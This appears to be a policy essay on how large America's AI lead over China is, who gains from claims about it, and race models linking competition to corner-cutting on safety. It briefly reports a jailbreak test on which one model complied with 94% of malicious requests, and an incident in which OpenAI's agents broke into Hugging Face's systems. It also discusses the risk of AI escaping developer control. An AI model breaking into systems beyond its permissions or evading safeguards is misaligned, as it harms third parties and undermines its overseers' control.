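A short lead can be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Once a leading developer finds that its model can do something dangerous, defenders can prepare before a similar model becomes freely available.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic says that with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, almost 20 times that year's monthly average. Five months passed before GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks. If Firefox's developers kept up April's pace for five months, they would fix about as many bugs as in eight years at the 2025 rate, although the pace would presumably fall as the easier bugs ran out. Firefox also has more engineers than most software projects, and a hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the fixes.

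The length of the warning depends on when anyone can download a model with the dangerous ability, whichever country it comes from. If a Chinese developer matched the American frontier but kept its model closed, China's own hackers might be able to use it while most criminals still couldn't.

Warning time also depends on safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test that used a common jailbreaking technique to try to make models ignore their safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

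A rule can give defenders more or less time to prepare. If a law holds back a finished American model for 30 days while defenders use it, defenders have 30 more days before attackers can try that model. If the law instead delays the model's training by 30 days and Chinese developers don't slow down, defenders have 30 fewer days to prepare for the Chinese model.

The value of a lead depends on whether it lasts longer than the repairs take. Five months might be enough to fix a browser but not to replace old control systems in power stations. A rule that cut the lead from five months to four would do little harm if defenders needed only two weeks, but it would leave them unprepared if they needed all five months.

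### Political freedom

Many people want the United States to stay ahead because they think a Chinese lead would be worse for freedom. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could replace them. The Chinese government has already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring in Xinjiang, and China exports similar technology to other authoritarian governments. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with a robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. He says he doesn't know which values are right, but he trusts democracies more because they can correct their mistakes.

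This is a strong argument against letting the Chinese Communist Party dominate the world, but a weaker one for protecting a lead of a few months. China's government doesn't need the world's best model to repress its own citizens, and the repression in Xinjiang happened while American AI was ahead. Controlling democracies would take far more power, probably the kind of decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner describes. An American lead might also reduce exports of Chinese surveillance systems, but only if buyers cared more about the best model than price.

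An American victory could threaten freedom too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Elections and courts are good reasons to expect better of an American government than of China's, but they depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order. AI could remove that protection in either country. The Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power might even make it more careful about building a system it couldn't control.

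The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher about Anthropic's case. It compares the company's beliefs to religious dogma and complains that the company is unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. That seems unfair to what Anthropic says about repression in China, since the repression is well documented. The criticism has more force against the claim that the country with the most capable models will shape the rules for everyone else. Anthropic itself acknowledges that China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply.

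It would matter enormously which government had a lead of a few months if that lead could give it lasting control over the others. But if lasting control required a lead of several years, a rule that shortened the United States' lead by one month would have little effect on whether people in other countries remained free.

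## Who makes these claims and what they stand to gain

Most people who publicly estimate the American lead also want the government to do something. Depending on what they want, they need the lead to look small or large. The same company may even want it to look small to Congress and large to investors.

### American AI companies

A small lead helps an AI company argue for lighter rules or public money. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report retold in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

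In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected every proposal to it. OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested restricting Chinese models, which would have protected OpenAI from a cheaper competitor. OpenAI doesn't always ask for this protection. After Kimi K3 came out, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed having more models.

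Other companies pay separate groups to make the argument. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

Anthropic cites the small American lead over China as a reason for export controls. Keeping chips from Chinese developers also weakens Anthropic's competitors, and a safety law is less of a burden to the company if it already does most of what the law requires. Dario Amodei may believe everything he says about China, but his company would still gain from export controls.

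### Nvidia

Nvidia gains if Washington believes that export controls can't keep China behind. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). His description of the gap between the US and China changed several times in 2025. The last of that year's statements below comes from Fortune (2025).

| Date | Occasion | What Huang said |
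|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Technology conference | China's AI models are "right behind" |
| Late October 2025 | Nvidia conference in Washington | "We are well ahead today", though America could lose |
| 5 November 2025 | Financial Times conference in London | "China is going to win the AI race" |
| Later that day | Written statement | China is "nanoseconds behind" |
| Early December 2025 | Remarks on chips and energy | Nvidia is "generations ahead" on AI chips |
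| 3 December 2026 | Senate testimony | America "must win"; no estimate of the gap |

Some of these statements are compatible. China could be close in models and far behind in chips, and a country that is ahead today could still lose. But Huang said "well ahead" and "nanoseconds behind" within about a week of each other, and the two are hard to reconcile unless he was counting chips the first time and only models the second. He predicted a Chinese victory just after Trump had kept the ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China. He also complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips.

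By 2026 Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally, and Huang was talking more about security. In June he told shareholders that national security came before sales (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). He still argued against tighter controls in a statement to two House committees on 1 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarised his reasoning as a fear that restrictions would give Huawei a protected market.

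Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should have the best chips first and "more of them than any other country" (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This standard would permit very large sales to China, because an American advantage of 1.1 to 1 would satisfy it as well as one of 30 to 1.

Huang had also been certain for years that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he expressed none of that certainty in his House testimony. In the Senate he said only that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This is a reason to want other evidence for claims his sales depend on, though it doesn't make him wrong about Huawei.

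### Elected officials and the armed forces

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, opened Huang's hearing by saying that there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development, but she also accused Huang of putting profit before national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both speeches. Neither senator said how far ahead the United States was.

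People who warned of a narrowing lead didn't need a figure for it, because a race justifies urgent action whether a country is slightly ahead or slightly behind. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A president can also take credit for the lead while warning that his opponents would lose it, as Trump did when he postponed his order on model testing.

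Some officials have had closer ties to the industry. Transformer lists David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, though according to a White House ethics waiver he had sold or was selling most of his AI holdings. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. These donations made up about 2.5% of the $239 million he raised, and are more likely to have bought access than a policy.

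A strong rival helps the armed forces and their suppliers justify a larger military budget, as it did for the US Air Force in the 1950s. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, whose chief executive says either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

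Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had a $249 million Pentagon deal, but it won that deal in 2022, so his testimony could not have helped secure it. The official who dismissed Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI did so even though such a project would have given intelligence agencies more to do.

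### CAISI

CAISI, the American government's tester, is part of the Commerce Department, as Shen noted in the report on Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. The department promotes American business and licenses chip exports. A large lead helps it sell American AI abroad and supports the administration's view that light regulation works. When CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicised the result as a sign of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

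But the department could also cite a finding that the lead is small, if it wanted tighter export controls or more money to enforce them. CAISI's superiors therefore don't always want the same answer, and its testing record is a better guide to its reliability than guesses about motive.

### Chinese developers and state media

Chinese developers want customers and investors, so they gain from appearing close to the frontier. State media gain too, because a small gap suggests that American chip controls have failed. China Daily, which the Communist Party's publicity department runs, promoted the 3% gap reported in October 2026. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since.

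Zhang's recent figure is close to some independent estimates from 2026, though at the low end of the range. His earlier figure of two or three years looks much too high, since Epoch AI never measured a gap of more than 14 months between 2023 and 2025. Starting from that figure makes the Chinese recovery look more dramatic than it was.

The same article quoted Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.AI, as saying that China still had to catch up in advanced chips, basic AI design and original research. This runs against Z.AI's interest in looking strong, although a Chinese scientist who wants more state support for chips would have a reason to point out the weakness.

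### Think tanks, safety groups and evaluators

Schmidt's commission closed in October 2021, and the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project opened the same month. The AI Now Institute points out that Schmidt and the former security official Ylli Bajraktari led both. The new group soon warned that America was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. The group focuses on competition with China, so it would have less to do if the competition were not close.

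Safety groups have funders too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some of whose former staff helped design Biden's chip controls. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article criticising the race story. The foundation has paid for work on both sides of the question, so readers can't infer a study's conclusions from who funded it.

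Leopold Aschenbrenner's interest is harder to classify. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, which urged a huge build-out of computing power to beat China, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his argument but, unlike most commentators, he also loses money if his forecast of an AI boom is wrong.

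Companies that test models depend on developers for early access, and a law requiring outside testing would bring them more work. Some also take money from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which Kimi K3 did poorly, and had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, was slow to disclose this and later said it should have been more open. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to check for cheating, but the arrangement is still relevant when comparing OpenAI's models with Chinese ones on FrontierMath.

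### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal filings show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and that Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. AI companies and their executives have put far more into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched the largest of these networks, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A competing network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

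The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks then became more cautious, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog said broke disclosure rules. Despite the networks' caution, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, and so did their biggest general election bet, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’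 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but candidates lose for many reasons and Public First had an obvious interest in that explanation.

The super PACs' advertisements often had little to do with China. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future cites the Chinese threat when it explains its purpose, but the super PACs evidently thought other messages would win more votes.

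### How to judge an interested claim

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. In Starrs and Slabaugh's *Will China win the AI race?* (2025), Greg Slabaugh, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London who doesn't sell chips, answered yes. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, the journalist Croucher (2026) also wanted America to accelerate. Critics of race talk also have interests. AI Now campaigns for tougher regulation, and safety groups raise money by warning about danger.

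A speaker's interest in a claim makes their word less informative. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the lead is under six months or over. A lobbyist whose argument depends on a small lead might say it is under six months 95% of the time if that were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the lobbyist say so should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only about 51%. Someone with no such interest might say it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, which should raise the reader's confidence to about 86%. If the lobbyist also offers test results, the reader can check those separately.

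Four questions help a reader to decide how much to rely on a speaker's word.

**Does the claim run against the speaker's interest?** To some extent, Tang's remarks about China's weaknesses do, and so does the poll in which Schmidt's group found that most Americans would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules. It isn't always clear which claim would hurt the speaker, though. An American company that admits its lead is tiny may worry its investors, but it also strengthens its case in Washington.

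**Is the claim consistent with the speaker's other positions?** Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that some of the people who most loudly cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules also support selling it chips, and he names Sacks as an example. Sacks argues that America wins if the world runs on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Huawei's. His positions are consistent if the race is about market share, but then a lead of six to nine months in models isn't the lead that matters, and he shouldn't use it as an argument against testing them.

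Alexander has a similar reply to people who say that chip controls only make Chinese researchers more efficient. If having fewer chips helped researchers, strict safety rules that left American companies with fewer chips should help them too. Nobody who makes the first argument seems to accept this conclusion. Amodei is more consistent, since he wants both chip controls and safety rules, but both policies may also benefit Anthropic.

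Huang's estimate of the lead changed with his audience within about a week in 2025, and then again within a day. New evidence can justify a change, but no major Chinese model or chip explains his. Comparing what a company tells legislators about its competitors with what it tells investors in the same month can help show whether its estimate depends on the audience.

A claim is easier to judge when the speaker names a result that would prove it wrong. "Nanoseconds behind" can't be tested. Sacks's range in months is better, but he didn't say which models or tests he meant. The forecasters who named an index and a date risked being proved wrong.

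A speaker who fails all four tests can still be right, but their case then needs evidence that other people can check.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that people who stood to gain from the race story created it. The central claim of his May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*, extracted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many of its promoters gain from it through investments, looser rules or influence. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

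Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, gives more of the evidence. AI+, China's most detailed national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI in industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China was open to cooperating on AI risks and that the United States should use that openness.

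One good reply is that Chinese companies may be holding back because they lack chips. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, but a company that can't buy enough chips has little use for $13 billion. If China would race once it had the chips, the evidence of restraint is also evidence that export controls work.

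China's government could also change its mind. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and government plans from 2025 can't rule that out. The party journal Qiushi was discussing an intelligence explosion by November 2026, though as a danger, not a goal.

A close competitor can matter even if it isn't racing. Alexander agrees that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence. He thinks they are pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, in which China stays a year or two behind in models and tries to win on adoption. But a Chinese model that is good at hacking is dangerous regardless of why its developer built it.

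Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strongest against the belief that both countries are in a winner-takes-all race. It is much less useful for judging whether Chinese models are three months behind or eight. His list of people who profit from the story helps to explain why it spread, but some of them may have been right for other reasons, and Transformer accepts that some are sincere.

He also warns that the story could become self-fulfilling. If Beijing began to race because it believed Washington was racing, he would be right about the cause, but American legislators would then face a real race.

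## What belief in a close race does to safety effort

Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that talk of a race could start one is a version of the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations. One country takes a precaution, such as enlarging its army, and a rival unsure of its intentions sees a threat. The rival responds with its own precautions, which seem to confirm the first country's fears. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight.

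*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a loop of this kind. The United States restricted chip exports to protect its lead. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each government could point to the other's moves as evidence of a race. But the fund is weaker evidence of a loop than it looks, because it was China's third in a decade and the first came long before the US controls.

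AI may be especially prone to this problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, so each side has to guess how strong the other is. Even a false claim about the gap can shape that guess.

The effect of claims that a lead is narrowing depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so beliefs about the other side don't affect its choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, since a race could end in war or loss of control, and it races only because it expects the other to. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. Holding back is better if the rival is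 more than 50% likely to hold back too. A speech that lowers officials' estimate of that chance from 60% to 40% would therefore lead them to race, even though the rival's plans haven't changed.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again, so *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk.

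*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of race talk, of a race and of winning one. Race talk can do harm even if nobody races, because it makes cooperation and open debate about risks harder. A race can do harm even if nobody wins, because competitors cut corners on safety and may end up in conflict. Winning could give the winner too much power. Some British experts made a similar point in a 2026 essay collection. They thought race talk was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

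### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how a race affects safety, and much of the later work extends it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

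Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these results.

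| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | In this example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(2e) | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | x/2 | 33% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/e | Δ | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by 0.1 would raise that chance by about five percentage points but add about five points to its chance of causing a disaster, so it gains nothing. A team that knows only its own capability takes less care the weaker it is, because a weak team can win only against an even weaker one.

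When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower must cut its own to just under s − Δ to overtake it. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The follower does better by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety level to Δ/e and stays in front.

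Knowing a rival's position can raise the risk of disaster. A leader with a capability of 1.6 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.5, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is 0.4, it takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs the benefit from discovering a distant one.

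Armstrong and colleagues don't consider false beliefs, but their formula suggests that a false claim of a close race could make the leader less careful. A leader that knows it is ahead by 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.6. If someone convinced it that its lead was only 0.1, it would cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 90% even though the rival hadn't changed.

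Claims of a narrowing lead usually come with a warning about how terrible it would be to lose, and the warning has a similar effect because it raises enmity. With a known lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to treat China as a close competitor, so they have little reason to exaggerate this danger.

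More information sometimes makes disaster less likely. If µ and e are both 0.5, so that skimping on safety matters more than capability and the teams are less hostile, the chance of disaster is 67% when every team's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With five teams instead of two in the main example, the chance of disaster is 60% if the teams know nothing and about 67% in both other cases. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and less safe. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. This matters for AI because several American companies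 are competing at the frontier.

The percentages aren't forecasts for AI. They depend on an invented scale and strong assumptions: the team with the higher score always wins, safety reduces performance by the same amount for every team, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team knows how risky its choices are.

### When knowing the gap makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

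1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, and a 99% chance if m is 50.

In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, making capabilities public lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. If luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners to beat a close rival, so learning that a rival is close does less harm. Secrecy still does harm, because a weak state may cut corners in the hope that its rival is weak too. If it could see that the rival was far ahead, it would know that cutting corners was probably pointless.

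Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and its secrecy helped it avoid a race. Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race, while uncertainty about Soviet missiles led the United States to race in the late 1950s. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and Argentina and Brazil also had diplomatic and economic reasons for restraint.

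Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take to build. The United States spent heavily on building one, and its scientists grew more secretive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence could encourage a confident front-runner to race.

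Nobody has measured m for AI. It would be high if more computing power reliably produced better models and the first country to automate AI research then widened its lead. It would be much lower if companies kept overtaking one another and no lead lasted. A claim that a few months will decide everything therefore implies that m is high, and officials who believe it could take more risks even if the lead stayed the same.

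Two of the model's extensions make AI look more dangerous. In the first, risk rises if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state then suffers from its rival's carelessness and has less reason to be careful itself. This seems to describe AI well, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no one had won a race. In the second, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, if the autocracy is less concerned about disasters.

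### What a distant follower does

Economists study patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention that only one of them can patent. In a well-known 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, firms put in less effort as the gap between them widens, and a distant follower may give up. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and staying in the race costs $20 million. A firm just behind the leader, with a 45% chance of winning, expects to make $25 million by continuing. A firm with a 10% chance expects to lose $10 million, so it drops out, and the leader can then reduce its effort.

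This result holds only if just one firm can win the prize, both firms can see their positions in the race, and the loser loses only what it has spent. AI fits these conditions poorly. A Chinese company doesn't need a patent to use an idea from an American one, and a government that fears permanent domination expects defeat to take more than the money it spent. More effort in a patent race is also usually good for the public, because the invention arrives sooner, but in an AI race some of that effort may come at the expense of safety.

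A distant follower may also take more risks instead of giving up. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), moderately hostile rivals are fairly cautious, and the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But between bitter rivals, a wide gap can make the race more dangerous, because a capable follower may gamble on an unsafe technology to get ahead. Anyone who wants a commanding US lead for safety's sake therefore also has to consider how hostile China would be after losing its chance to catch up.

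The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies agreements in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such an agreement can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants as competing companies in a simple race. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner's risk of losing everything rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%,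 60% or 90% depending on the version.

Participants often chose unsafe development, even when the risk could reach 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that risk-averse people would choose safety more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. When a participant was level with their rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the participant's odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8.

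The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Participants could also see the exact score, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a false claim about the score. It gives clearer evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness, which several AI companies say they might also do.

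### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Each has left itself a way to do less if competitors don't take similar precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI tracks such capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and may lower its safeguards only in the area concerned. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information supporting its claim that they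 are.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements" and then listed much the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. The conditions make the clause narrower than that line alone suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them. A claim that China is close behind wouldn't be enough to trigger the clause, which depends on a rival's safeguards and not on the size of the lead.

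Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society unless everyone with equally capable systems uses them. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a particular incident or a public announcement.

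Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and urged the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause whenever it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes a delay over catastrophic risk depend largely on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. An estimate of the gap between companies could therefore directly affect whether Anthropic slows down.

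None of the three companies appears to have announced using such a clause, though OpenAI may already have had an opportunity to use its own. By September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, whose ability to build cyberattacks was close to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and developers can't enforce safeguards on a model that others run themselves. A company can also revise its whole policy, as Anthropic did, instead of invoking a clause in it.

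OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that summer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% more computing power and that the company was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI placed a model at its highest danger level for the first time and said that this required stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*).

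These measures count against any simple theory that a close race reduces safety effort. OpenAI took them just after Kimi K3 made the race with China look closer than ever. If the extra 20% applied to all of OpenAI's training, it would shorten a national lead by one to two months under the conversion used for Alexander's estimate. That is about ten times as much as the light rules he considered would shorten it. But OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, so the case may show only that an accident can outweigh competitive pressure for a while.

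### Does restraint help less careful firms?

The usual defence of these clauses is that a careful company can't make the world safer by stopping alone. Less careful companies would take the lead, and the careful one would lose its influence over customers, governments and technical standards, along with access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research. Anthropic gave reasons like these for its 2026 revision, and OpenAI has since argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

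Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this defence only partial support. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To stay in front, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. If it keeps full precautions instead, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster is about 30%. The careful team loses the race, as the defence predicts, but everyone is safer because the follower can win with a higher safety level than the leader would have chosen to stay ahead.

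The answer changes if the rival will be careless no matter what the leader does. Suppose the rival's safety level is always 0.2. If the leader keeps full precautions, the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader cuts its own safety level to just under 0.5, the leader wins and the chance is about 50%. The defence is therefore much stronger against a reckless rival than against one that cuts corners only because it feels pressed. A company that uses this defence should have evidence of which kind of rival it faces.

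OpenAI's condition about overall risk should be easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already download a model that helps them build a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, because they would have used the first. But the danger of an AI system escaping its developer's control is separate at each company. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 19%.

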